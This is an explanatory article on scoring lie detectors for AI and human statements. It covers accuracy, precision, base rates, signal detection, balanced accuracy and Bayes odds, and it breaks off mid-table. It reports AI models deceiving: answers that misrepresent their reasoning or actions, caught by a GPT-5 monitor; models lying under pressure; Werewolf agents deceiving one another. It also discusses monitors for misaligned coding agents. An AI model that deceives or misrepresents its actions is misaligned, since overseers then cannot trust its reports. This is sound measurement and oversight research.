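# Scoring AI lie detection when truths and lies are unevenly split: accuracy, precision, ROC and precision-recall curves, and the Brier score

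## How a judgement of honesty is scored

Automated lie detection uses a computer system to decide whether someone is lying. The system may be a language model that is given a transcript and asked whether the speaker is truthful, or an AI player in a game that has to work out which other players to believe. It may also be a small statistical model that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes internally while producing an answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses *judge* for any classifier that rates a model's responses, and the word fits all of these systems.

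A lie is not the same thing as a false statement. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, work with a common definition: the speaker says something false while believing it to be false. An honest mistake doesn't count, so a judge can't do the job by checking facts alone. (Everyday usage typically asks for an intention to deceive as well.)

The older line of research is about judging whether people are honest. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, surveyed 25 years of this work and found 289 reports, about four in ten of them on fake reviews. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four language models more varied material, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and interviews in which people denied having cheated.

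In newer work, the speaker is itself an AI system. For GPT-5's system card, the safety document released with the model in 2025, OpenAI ran a monitor over a large sample of conversations. The monitor read each model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, and looked for answers that misrepresented that reasoning or the actions the model had taken. Cooney and colleagues compare a judge of this kind with three others that don't read the reasoning. Two of those use the model's activations, and the third uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own possible replies.

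### Flags and suspicion scores

A judge can answer in two forms. A *flag* is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a statement is a lie. A *suspicion score* is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that rises with the judge's confidence that the statement is a lie.

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) have language models play Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority must mislead the rest to survive. After each public statement, all the other players record both a flag and a score from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certainty of deception).

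The judge flags every statement that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags both a statement that scores 0.55 and one that scores 0.95, and the difference between their scores is lost. Whoever runs the judge picks the threshold, and a different choice can change the results a good deal even if the judge stays the same.

For example, OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes a monitor that grades the conduct of coding agents from 0 to 4 for misalignment, a wider category than lying. Staff had labelled 63 transcripts as borderline cases of severity 3. The monitor caught 69% of them when it flagged grades of 3 and above, and 98.2% when it also flagged grade 2. A lower threshold also sends more harmless transcripts to human reviewers, who at OpenAI mainly read those graded 3 and 4.

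### The four possible outcomes

Each statement falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is a lie and whether the judge flagged it. For example, in an invented set of 1,000 statements, 50 are lies, and the judge flags 40 of the lies and 95 of the truths.

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "truthful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement is a lie | 40 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 50 |
| Statement is true to the speaker's belief | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (cleared) | 950 |
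| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

In standard terms, caught lies are true positives, missed lies are false negatives, truths flagged as lies are false positives, and cleared truths are true negatives. "Positive" here refers to lies because they are what the judge is looking for. All the basic rates are calculated from these four counts.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | lies as a share of all statements | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
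| Recall | share of lies that the judge flags | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | share of truths that the judge flags | 95 / 950 = 10% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 895 / 1,000 = 89.5% |
| Precision of "lie" | share of "lie" verdicts that are right | 40 / 135 = 29.6% |
| Precision of "truthful" | share of "truthful" verdicts that are right | 855 / 865 = 98.8% |

Most of the confusion about these measures starts with their denominators. Recall is the share of lies that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of truths that it flags, so both are calculated along the rows of the first table. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so it is calculated down a column. Neither recall nor the false alarm rate gives the share of flags that are right or wrong. In the example, recall is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%, but 95 of the 135 flags (70.4%)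 are wrong.

### Accuracy when few statements are lies

An accuracy of 89.5% is lower than what a judge would score by answering "truthful" every time. That judge would catch none of the lies, but it would get all 950 truths right, for an accuracy of 95%.

Compared with the always-"truthful" judge, a judge that flags statements as lies gains a right answer for every lie it flags and loses one for every truth it flags. The judge in the table gains 40 right answers this way and loses 95, so it finishes 55 below the always-"truthful" judge's 950. A judge therefore beats the always-"truthful" one on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are on lies. With a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, that happens when lies make up more than one in nine statements.

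Uneven classes also make accuracy misleading for real classifiers. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on sets with as many lies as truths, where guessing gets 50%. For sets in which one class makes up 90% of the statements, they estimated 83.6%. The second figure is higher but is the worse result, because naming the larger class every time would score 90%.

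Choosing between two judges by accuracy can also favour the wrong one. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses from language models, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The judges were detecting violations rather than lies, but the counting is the same. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B was more accurate, at 89.5% to Judge A's 84.7%, but a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 91.7%.

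Collot and colleagues prefer A because they score judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. One could argue for B, which misses 16 more violations but wrongly flags 64 fewer innocent responses. That might be a fair trade if each false alarm takes up an hour of somebody's time. Choosing by plain accuracy is hard to defend, because it treats a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad, whatever harm each does. Reporting recall and the false alarm rate side by side avoids this. It also exposes the judge that always answers "truthful", since both of its rates are zero.

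### What a verdict is worth

Precision is the share of a judge's verdicts of one kind that are right, so it tells someone who receives a flag how likely that flag is to be right. The invented judge has two precisions, because its "lie" verdicts are right 29.6% of the time and its "truthful" verdicts 98.8% of the time. If a paper reports "precision" without naming the class, readers can't tell which of the two it means.

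In medical terms, the share of flagged statements that are lies is the positive predictive value, and the share of cleared statements that are truths is the negative predictive value. Collot and colleagues note that swapping which class counts as positive turns one into the other. For recall, the swap only exchanges the two figures, the 80% of lies that the judge flags and the 90% of truths that it clears.

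Both precision figures can also mislead unless they are compared with the base rates. The 98.8% is high mostly because 95% of the statements were truthful; a judge that always answers "truthful" has a precision of 95%. The 29.6% is low, but it is nearly six times the 5% base rate of lies. A person who reads only the 135 flagged statements will come across 40 of the 50 lies, for about an eighth of the work of reading everything. The judge is therefore good at picking out statements for a closer look, but its verdict would be terrible grounds for an accusation, because about 70% of the statements it flags are truthful.

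A judge can also have high precision for "lie" but flag so few responses that it misses most lies. In a second comparison by Collot and colleagues, on whether responses kept to a required format, one judge flagged 40 of 1,000 responses, all correctly, but 200 should have been flagged. Its precision was 100% and its recall was 20%.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the judge stays the same. With 500 lies and 500 truths, the invented judge catches 400 lies and raises 50 false alarms, so 88.9% of its "lie" verdicts are right, up from 29.6%. The precision of its "truthful" verdicts drops to 81.8%. Recall and the false alarm rate don't change.

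The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a hypothetical test that catches half of all deceptive people and, on the report's figures, wrongly flags between 11% and 12% of truthful ones. Among criminal suspects with a 50% chance of guilt, 81% of those who fail the test are deceptive. Among employees of whom one in 1,000 is deceptive, only 0.4% of those who fail are deceptive. The exact values depend on a simple statistical model chosen for illustration, and the report warns against taking them literally, but a person who fails the test is less likely to be deceptive when deception is rarer in the group tested.

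Test sets tend to contain a high proportion of lies, which raises precision. Markowitz and Levine note that lies were more common in their materials than in everyday communication, most of which is honest. Precision measured on such a set will usually be higher than it would be in ordinary use.

A published precision is hard to use without the base rate. OpenAI estimated that its monitor for GPT-5 had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, but gave no base rate for the set. On representative traffic, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking.

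If half the internal set had been deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false alarm rate of nearly 20%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged at least about a fifth of the real traffic, but it flagged far less. So probably either deceptive conversations were a small minority of the internal set, or its honest conversations were much harder to recognise as honest than ordinary ones are. Either way, applying the 81% to real traffic requires a further assumption about how common deception is there.

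The 4.8% and 2.1% are the shares of responses that were flagged, which can differ from the shares that were deceptive. For example, the invented judge flags 13.5% of the statements it assesses when 5% are lies.

### Discrimination and calibration

Suspicion scores can be good in two separate ways. *Discrimination* is how well they separate lies from truths, regardless of the threshold. A judge discriminates well if lies nearly always score higher than truths. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match the actual frequency of lies. Agarwal and colleagues explain that statements given a suspicion of 0.6 should be deceptive about 60% of the time.

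A judge can have good discrimination but poor calibration. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to each of the 50 lies in the example and 0.7 to each of the 950 truths. Its discrimination is perfect, and with a threshold of 0.8 it makes no mistakes. But anyone who took the scores as probabilities would expect 665 lies among the 950 statements that scored 0.7, and there are none. With a threshold of 0.5, which seems natural for a probability, the judge flags all 1,000 statements and its accuracy falls to 5%.

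A judge can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell lies from truths. For example, 5% of the statements in this set are lies, so a judge that gives every statement a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated on it.

Bad calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough labelled statements, researchers can work out that this judge's 0.7 means "almost certainly truthful" and convert its scores accordingly. No conversion will help the judge that gives every statement the same score. Researchers therefore assess discrimination with ROC and precision-recall curves, which show a judge's performance at every threshold, and use measures such as the Brier score to assess the scores as probabilities.

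### Where the labels come from

In an invented example, we decide which 50 statements are lies. In real data, the label usually comes from the speaker's own report, as in the Werewolf games of Agarwal and colleagues; from a contradicted belief, as in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), where a model lies if its answer under pressure conflicts with what it says when asked neutrally; or from an assigned role, as when an experimenter tells half the participants to make something up. Any of these labels can be wrong. Participants told to lie may draw on true memories, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead make it role-play or change what it believes. Loconte and colleagues found labels that were both clear and verifiable in only 36 of their 289 reports.

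## Language models judging human statements: accuracy and response bias

In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model that newer ones have long since replaced, to judge whether people in recordings were lying. Across 12 experiments, they varied how common lies were, how long the recordings ran, whether the model got video or only sound, and which persona it adopted, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate. A Michigan State University news release, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), reports over 19,000 "AI participants", each of which was a run of the same model.

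In a short interrogation experiment described in Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies (its recall) and 19.5% of the truths. It therefore labeled 80.5% of the truths as lies, a false alarm rate almost as high as its recall.

### Accuracy and the share of lies

Those two percentages don't settle how accurate the judge is, because accuracy also depends on how many of the statements are lies. If *b* is the base rate, then

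accuracy = *b* × (accuracy on lies) + (1 − *b*) × (accuracy on truths)

Overall accuracy is a straight line in *b* that runs from the accuracy on truths at *b* = 0 (no lies) to the accuracy on lies at *b* = 1 (all lies). For the judge in the interrogation, it starts at 19.5% and rises by 6.6 points for every 10-point increase in the base rate.

| Share of lies | Accuracy | Precision of "lie" |
|---|---|---|
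| 10% | 26.1% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 52.7% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 79.2% | 90.6% |

This judge's accuracy could correctly be reported as 26% or as 79%, depending on the share of lies. In every row, the precision of "lie" is barely higher than the share of lies, so an accusation from this judge is very weak evidence that a statement is a lie. The judge is more accurate than a constant answer only when lies make up between 48.4% and 57.9% of the statements. Below that range, always answering "truthful" is more accurate, and above it, always answering "lie" is.

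Deception researchers call this line the Park-Levine probability model. Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine published it in 2001 with human judges in mind. People tend to believe what they hear, so they judge truths more accurately than lies, and their accuracy falls as lies become more common. Gemini's accuracy in the interrogation instead rises steeply as lies become more common.

The model assumes that accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies each stay the same when the proportion of lies changes. This is plausible if the judge sees one statement at a time and doesn't know the proportion. It is less plausible if the lies also differ in kind when they are rarer.

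The lowest figure in the 2025 experiments was an accuracy of 15.9%, on interviews where human judges get over 70% right. Markowitz and Levine had used an "ecological" base rate, one closer to everyday life, where lies are rare. On the line above, the judge from the short interrogation can't score below 19.5% at any base rate, so the model must have judged an even larger share of honest speakers to be lying in these interviews. If a tenth of the interviews were lies, for instance, it judged at most 17.7% of the truthful ones to be truthful.

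An accuracy of 15.9% doesn't necessarily mean that reversing the model's verdicts would make it a good lie detector. When a tenth of the statements are lies, a judge that always answers "lie" scores 10%, but its verdicts, reversed or not, don't help distinguish lies from truths.

The longer interviews provide better evidence of reversed judgement. Cohen reports an accuracy of about 42.7% for them, and the preprint, *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, describes the model as below chance even before the drop to 15.9%. If half of those interviews were lies, the model accused a larger share of honest people than of liars.

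### Truth bias and lie bias

A judge with a *truth bias* tends to answer "truthful" whatever the statement, and one with a *lie bias* tends to answer "lie". Researchers usually measure the share of statements judged truthful and count anything over 50% as truth bias. This threshold only makes sense if half the statements are true. One set of interviews in the 2026 study by Markowitz and Levine had 62 honest speakers and 5 liars, so a flawless judge would have called 92.5% of them truthful.

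*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, is the standard source on how well people detect lies. Average accuracy was about 54%, with people correctly judging 61% of truths and 47% of lies. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with language models. The people judged 59% to 64% of statements truthful, and the models 67% to 99%.

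On a set with as many lies as truths, accuracy and the share judged truthful are enough to work out how a judge did on each class. Suppose we add the two together:

- A truth that the judge gets right counts twice, as a right answer and as a "truthful" verdict. A truth that it gets wrong doesn't count at all.
- A lie counts once whatever happens. If the judge catches it, that adds to accuracy; if not, that adds to the "truthful" verdicts.

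Half the statements are lies, so the sum is 0.5 plus the accuracy on truths. Rearranging gives

accuracy on truths = accuracy + share judged truthful − 0.5

accuracy on lies = accuracy − share judged truthful + 0.5

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested eight models on 100 truthful and 100 deceptive hotel reviews, an even split, so the formulas apply. With a neutral prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was right 52.5% of the time and judged 92.5% of the reviews truthful. It therefore got 95% of the truths right (52.5 + 92.5 − 50) and 10% of the lies. Random guessing would have had nearly the same overall accuracy but caught about half the lies.

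Barkett and colleagues propose that working through intermediate steps before answering makes reasoning models less likely to accept a statement as true. On average, the reasoning models in their main comparison judged 59.3% of reviews truthful, compared with 71.0% for non-reasoning models. But the pattern doesn't hold for every company's models. With the neutral prompt, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model V3 judged only 60% truthful, far fewer than its reasoning model R1. The best of the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, got 74% of truths and 75% of lies right when the prompt mentioned that the text might be deceptive.

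A general lean towards answering "truthful" is enough to produce high accuracy on truths and low accuracy on lies. Barkett and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, but no user had expressed an opinion about the reviews in these prompts.

The prompt can change a model's response bias. Stating in the prompt that half the reviews were deceptive removed most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's bias toward judging them truthful. It judged 55.5% of the reviews truthful, down from 79.5% with the neutral prompt. It correctly identified 50% of the lies, up from 33%, but only 61% of the truths, down from 92%, so its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.5%.

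Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, found that the direction of the bias depended on the prompt. They collected written arguments from people, some of whom didn't believe what they were arguing for. Language models, including larger ones, classified most of the arguments as truthful, but prompting the models to reason step by step biased them towards "deceptive" instead. The models performed near chance on these arguments.

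In the 2025 experiments by Markowitz and Levine, Gemini's bias also varied with the subject of the statements. It judged more than three-quarters of the people in cheating interrogations to be liars. When people talked about their friends, it judged 71.7% of the statements truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. In their 2026 paper, the same researchers summarized the personas as having made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias.

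### Sensitivity and criterion

A judge's accuracy depends both on how well it distinguishes lies from truths and on how readily it says "lie". Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

Signal detection theory assumes that every statement produces some amount of suspicion in the judge, which calls the statement a lie if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. The amounts for truths and for lies form two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for lies usually centred somewhat higher. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the centres, in the same units. A positive c is a truth bias, because the judge needs more suspicion before it answers "lie", and a negative c is a lie bias.

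To calculate them, let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

In the short interrogation, Gemini's false alarm rate of 80.5% puts the threshold 0.86 standard deviations below the centre of the truths, and its recall of 85.8% puts the threshold 1.07 below the centre of the lies. The two centres are therefore only 0.21 apart (d′ = 0.21), and the threshold is 0.97 below their midpoint (c = −0.97).

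With a d′ of 0.21, the score distributions for truths and lies overlap almost completely. Moving the threshold to the midpoint between them would remove the lie bias, but the judge would still classify only about 54% of truths and 54% of lies correctly.

Bond and DePaulo's averages for people, a recall of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%, give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.20 and a criterion (c) of +0.18. On these figures, Gemini told liars from honest people about as well as the average person does. The criterion differed greatly, however, with people leaning slightly towards belief and the model heavily towards accusation. The comparison is rough because the human averages come from many studies with different material, but Higley also describes the model's accuracy in short interrogations as comparable to that of humans.

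Sensitivity (d′) is unstable when a judge nearly always gives the same answer. With the neutral prompt from Barkett and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 11 of the 200 hotel reviews as deceptive, and 10 of them were. Its accuracy was 54.5%, but its d′ was 1.04, about five times Gemini's. One more false alarm would have cut d′ to 0.77. The calculation also assumes bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't show whether that assumption holds.

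### Balanced accuracy and seven theories of lying

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on truths, needs no bell curves. *Youden's J*, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, has the same information on a different scale:

J = recall − false alarm rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Gemini's balanced accuracy in the short interrogation was 52.7%, the same as its accuracy when half the statements are lies, and its J was 0.053. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, such as one that always gives the same answer, has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a J of 0. Unlike d′, both measures depend on the threshold. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would raise Gemini's balanced accuracy to about 54%.

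Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four language models judge 700 statements according to seven theories of deception. For example, truth-default theory holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other, while the verifiability approach holds that liars will avoid details that somebody could check. Each prompt described the principles of one theory, and in half the runs a search system also supplied six passages from that theory's main works. The passages made no real difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The table covers all 39,200 judgements, and its last two columns can be calculated from the accuracies on truths and lies.

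| Theory | Accuracy | Judged truthful | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Balanced accuracy | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 58.8% | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 59.7% | −0.13 |
| Truth-default theory | 57.9% | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 50.8% | 1.17 |
| Verifiability approach | 55.2% | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 58.9% | −0.53 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 52.3% | 0.13 |
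| Four-factor theory | 53.2% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 43.8% | 51.8% | 0.20 |
| Information manipulation theory | 52.7% | 68.2% | 67.6% | 31.0% | 49.3% | 0.48 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 50.9% | 58.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 49.2% | 0.23 |

Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%, while the share of statements judged truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories did little to help the models tell lies from truths. They think a theory mostly gave the models a rule for answering when the text contained no useful clue. The wide spread in response bias (c) supports this.

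Accuracy is still a poor way to rank the theories. Markowitz and Levine aimed for as many lies as truths, but the cheating interviews contained few liars, and only 284 of the 700 statements (40.6%) were lies. Always answering "truthful" would have been right 59.4% of the time, more often than any of the seven theories. The uneven split favors truth-default theory, which ranks second on accuracy but fifth on balanced accuracy.

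It also breaks the formula for even splits, which would put truth-default theory's accuracy on truths at 96.0%. The actual figure is 88.7%. For any base rate *b*, the correct version is

accuracy on truths = (accuracy + share judged truthful − *b*) / (2 × (1 − *b*))

The smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences, because the 5,600 judgements for each theory are repeated judgements of the same 700 statements.

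Even balanced accuracy can mislead when it is pooled across different kinds of material. For interpersonal deception theory, the pooled figure was 49.2%, slightly worse than guessing. In the runs without retrieved passages, however, the theory's balanced accuracy was above 50% on four of the five sets of statements, including 57.4% on hotel reviews and 60.7% on court testimony. Under this theory, the models classified 91.6% of the hotel reviews as truthful, although half were deceptive, and classified most people in the cheating interviews as lying, although most were honest. Pooling combines these opposite biases and hides the models' slight ability to tell truths from lies.

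The hotel reviews may also make the models look better than they are. Without retrieved passages, the details-and-complications prompt led to 70.6% accuracy on hotel reviews but only 51.7% on people's opinions of their friends. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much of the reported success in detecting deception from text comes from how researchers collected the data. The truthful hotel reviews came from genuine sources, while researchers commissioned the deceptive ones separately. A judge could pick up on that difference without being good at detecting lies, which may partly explain o3's result on the same kind of reviews.

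### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues argue that balanced accuracy is the right measure for choosing between judges. They have a particular job in mind, which is to compare AI models by how often each one does something, with a judge doing the counting. If a share *x* of a model's responses are lies, the judge flags

flagged share = recall × *x* + false alarm rate × (1 − *x*)

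Researchers who know both error rates can calculate the true share from the flagged share. The difference between two models' flagged shares equals J times the true difference, so it shrinks to zero as J falls from 1 to 0.

The judge in the short interrogation had a J of 0.053. If one group lies 10% of the time and another 20%, this judge flags 81.0% of the first group's statements and 81.6% of the second's, so a ten-point difference in lying rates becomes a difference of about half a point in flag rates.

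Unlike precision, J doesn't change with the share of lies in the test set, or if "truthful" becomes the positive class.

Collot and colleagues compared metrics for choosing a judge in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five AI models to rank. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking the models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common average of precision and recall.

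However, J measures only how much of the difference between two models remains in a judge's results, and chance variation also affects the comparison. Collot and colleagues' Judge A has a recall of 75.9%, a false alarm rate of 14.5% and a J of 0.61. Judge B's figures are 56.6%, 7.5% and 0.49. Suppose each judge is used to compare two models that break a rule in 10% and 20% of their responses. For the measured difference to reach two standard errors, it takes about 380 responses from each model with Judge A and about 420 with Judge B, so A is better, consistent with its higher J.

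If the models break the rule in 1% and 2% of their responses, judge A needs about 27,700 responses from each model and judge B about 25,100. Nearly all the flags are now false alarms, and A raises twice as many as B. This extra noise outweighs A's higher recall. The simulation was unlikely to show this because it drew the models' true rates evenly from between 1% and 50%. In further runs, Collot and colleagues made violations rare in the labelled set used to choose the judge, which is different from making them rare in the models' responses.

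Another difficulty is that balanced accuracy doesn't weight errors by the harm they do. It gives the two classes equal weight, so the weight of each error depends entirely on the mix of responses in the labelled set. In Collot and colleagues' set, where 8.3% of the responses were violations, one missed violation lowers balanced accuracy by as much as 11 false alarms do. With 5% violations, one miss would count as much as 19 false alarms. Plain accuracy also ignores harm, because it counts every error equally.

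Judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch, so it is the better choice only if a missed violation does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. Choosing between the judges therefore requires an estimate of how much harm each kind of error does.

In a police interview or a job application, a false alarm is an accusation against an honest person. If a tenth of the statements are lies, a judge that catches one more liar but falsely accuses eight more honest people would get a higher balanced accuracy, a trade many people would find unacceptable. When monitoring an AI system for rare but dangerous deception, hundreds of false alarms per catch might be justified, provided that staff can dismiss them quickly. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that safety teams may prioritise recall.

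They also assume that a judge makes errors at the same rates for every model in the comparison, which they point out is false if a language model favours responses from itself or related models. The 2025 experiments with Gemini suggest that a change of subject could also change a judge's error rates. Gemini's false alarm rate was 80.5% in the short interrogation and, if half the statements about friends were lies, 20.6% on those statements. At these rates, it would flag honest people's statements about four times as often under interrogation as when they talked about their friends.

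## AI players accusing each other in Werewolf: why precision differs between groups

In WOLF, the benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues released in December 2025, the judges play in the same game as the speakers, unlike the models that judged hotel reviews and interviews as outsiders. The players have to decide whom to believe while the game is going on.

Each of the 100 games has eight AI players. Two are Werewolves, who kill one player every night. The other six don't know who the Werewolves are. Four of these six are ordinary Villagers, one is a Seer and one is a Doctor. Each night, the Seer can check whether a chosen player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor can protect one player from the attack. By day, the survivors debate in public and vote on whom to expel.

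After every public statement, the speaker privately labels it as honest or as one of four kinds of deception: omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players' flags are scored against this label, so a lie in WOLF is any statement that its speaker labels deceptive. This includes more than statements the speaker believes are false. For example, a Seer who keeps quiet about last night's check may label a statement an omission without having said anything untrue.

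### Recomputing the published rates

Agarwal and colleagues publish the four counts behind their results, so anyone can recompute the rates.

| | Players flag it | Players clear it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker labels it deceptive | 702 | 526 | 1,228 |
| Speaker labels it honest | 213 | 270 | 483 |
| Total | 915 | 796 | 1,711 |

The 1,711 are judgements, not statements, since one statement can have several judges. Of these, 1,228 are judgements of lies, a base rate of 71.8%. Truths were the larger class in most of the earlier examples, but here a player should expect a statement to be a lie before considering anything about it.

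| Measure | From the counts | As printed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of "lie" | 76.7% | 72% |
| Recall | 57.2% | 48% |
| False alarm rate | 44.1% | not given |
| Accuracy | 56.8% | 52% |
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The printed overall figures don't match the counts. The printed overall recall is 48%, but recall in the four groups that make up the total ranges from 51% to 61%, and pooled recall has to lie between the lowest and highest group values. The mismatch may come from averaging rather than an error. Agarwal and colleagues describe their metrics as means over 100 games, and a mean of per-game recalls can differ from pooled recall because it gives short and long games equal weight.

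Either way, the players do badly. Someone who flagged every statement would be right 71.8% of the time, 15 percentage points more often than the players.

### F1 and its always-flag baseline

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Written in counts, it is

F1 = 2 × caught lies / (2 × caught lies + false alarms + missed lies)

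The formula for precision doesn't count honest statements that the judge correctly identifies, so recognising one helps the judge's score only by avoiding a false alarm.

Researchers often turn to F1 when classes are uneven, because the judge that always answers "truthful" gets an F1 of 0. That is useful when lies are rare. When lies are common, the lazy strategy is to flag everything, and F1 rewards it. Such a judge has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate *b*, so

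F1 of flagging everything = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

At WOLF's base rate, flagging every statement as a lie would get an F1 of 0.84, higher than the players' 0.66. If 5% of statements were lies, flagging everything would get only 0.10, and an F1 of 0.66 would be impressive. An F1 is therefore nearly impossible to judge without the base rate.

F1 also changes with the choice of positive class, because the formula counts correct judgments only for that class. If "truthful" were the positive class in WOLF, the players' F1 would drop to 0.42 for the same judgments, a little under the 0.44 for calling everything truthful.

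The players' flags contain a little information, even though the players lose to the crude strategy of accusing everybody. They flag 57.2% of lies and 44.1% of truths, for a balanced accuracy of 56.5%. The village can expel only one player at a time, so a player who accuses everybody gives the others no help in choosing.

### Precision of each verdict, and lift

A precision of 76.7% sounds respectable until one compares it with the 71.8% that random flags would get. The usual way to make the comparison is *lift*, which is precision divided by the base rate:

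lift = precision / base rate

Flagging statements at random gives a lift of 1. In WOLF the lift is 76.7 / 71.8 = 1.07, so a flagged statement is 7% more likely to be a lie than a statement picked at random.

The players' "truthful" verdicts have a much lower precision than their "lie" verdicts, with only 270 of 796 right (33.9%). But only 28.2% of the judgements concern honest statements, so calling statements truthful at random would have a precision of 28.2%. The players' lift over that is 1.20. Their precision is above chance by similar amounts for "lie" verdicts (4.9 points) and "truthful" verdicts (5.7 points), so the large difference between 76.7% and 33.9% comes almost entirely from how common each class is.

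The players flag more than half of all statements as lies, including 44.1% of the honest ones. Their precision is high because there are few honest statements to accuse wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the high precision and low recall as a sign that the players are cautious judges who are usually right when they accuse, but players who flag this many statements aren't cautious.

Lift is awkward to compare across datasets because its maximum depends on the base rate. Precision can't exceed 100%, so lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate. In WOLF, even a perfect judge would have a lift of only 1.39. With a base rate of 5%, the limit is 20, and the invented judge in the opening example, with a precision of 29.6%, has a lift of 5.9. That is higher than WOLF's 1.07 partly because the judge is better and partly because the limit is higher.

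### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Working in odds helps separate the judge's skill from the base rate. The odds of a lie are the number of lies per truth. If 5% of statements are lies, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1/19.

Suppose a judge assesses *N* statements. It flags *N* × *b* × recall of the lies and *N* × (1 − *b*) × false alarm rate of the truths. Dividing one number by the other gives the odds that a flagged statement is a lie, and *N* cancels:

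odds after a flag = base-rate odds × (recall / false alarm rate)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The last factor is the *likelihood ratio* of a flag, which is the rate at which the judge flags lies divided by the rate at which it flags truths. A judge that flags at random has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its flags don't change the odds.

The invented judge has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so its likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 1/19 by 8 gives odds of 8/19 after a flag. That is 8 lies in every 27 flagged statements, a precision of 29.6%, as before.

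For the WOLF players, the base-rate odds are 1,228 / 483 = 2.54 and the likelihood ratio is 57.2 / 44.1 = 1.30. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3.30 after a flag, which is a precision of 76.7%.

A "truthful" verdict works the same way. Its likelihood ratio is the share of lies that the judge clears divided by the share of truths that it clears. In WOLF this is 42.8 / 55.9 = 0.77, which lowers the odds of a lie from 2.54 to 1.95. The statements that players clear therefore still include nearly two lies for every truth, which is why flagging every statement gives higher accuracy. A cleared statement would be more likely true than false only if the likelihood ratio were under 0.39, which would bring the odds below 1.

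### Splitting the gap between Villagers and Werewolves

Agarwal and colleagues also split the counts by role. Precision is 82% in the Villager row and 67% in the Werewolf row, but this difference does not by itself show that players judge much better in one group than in the other. The rates below come from the counts in each row.

| Row | Base rate | Precision of "lie" | Lift | Recall | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
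|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 72.7% | 81.6% | 1.12 | 60.9% | 36.6% | 1.66 |
| Werewolf | 63.4% | 66.5% | 1.05 | 58.1% | 50.6% | 1.15 |
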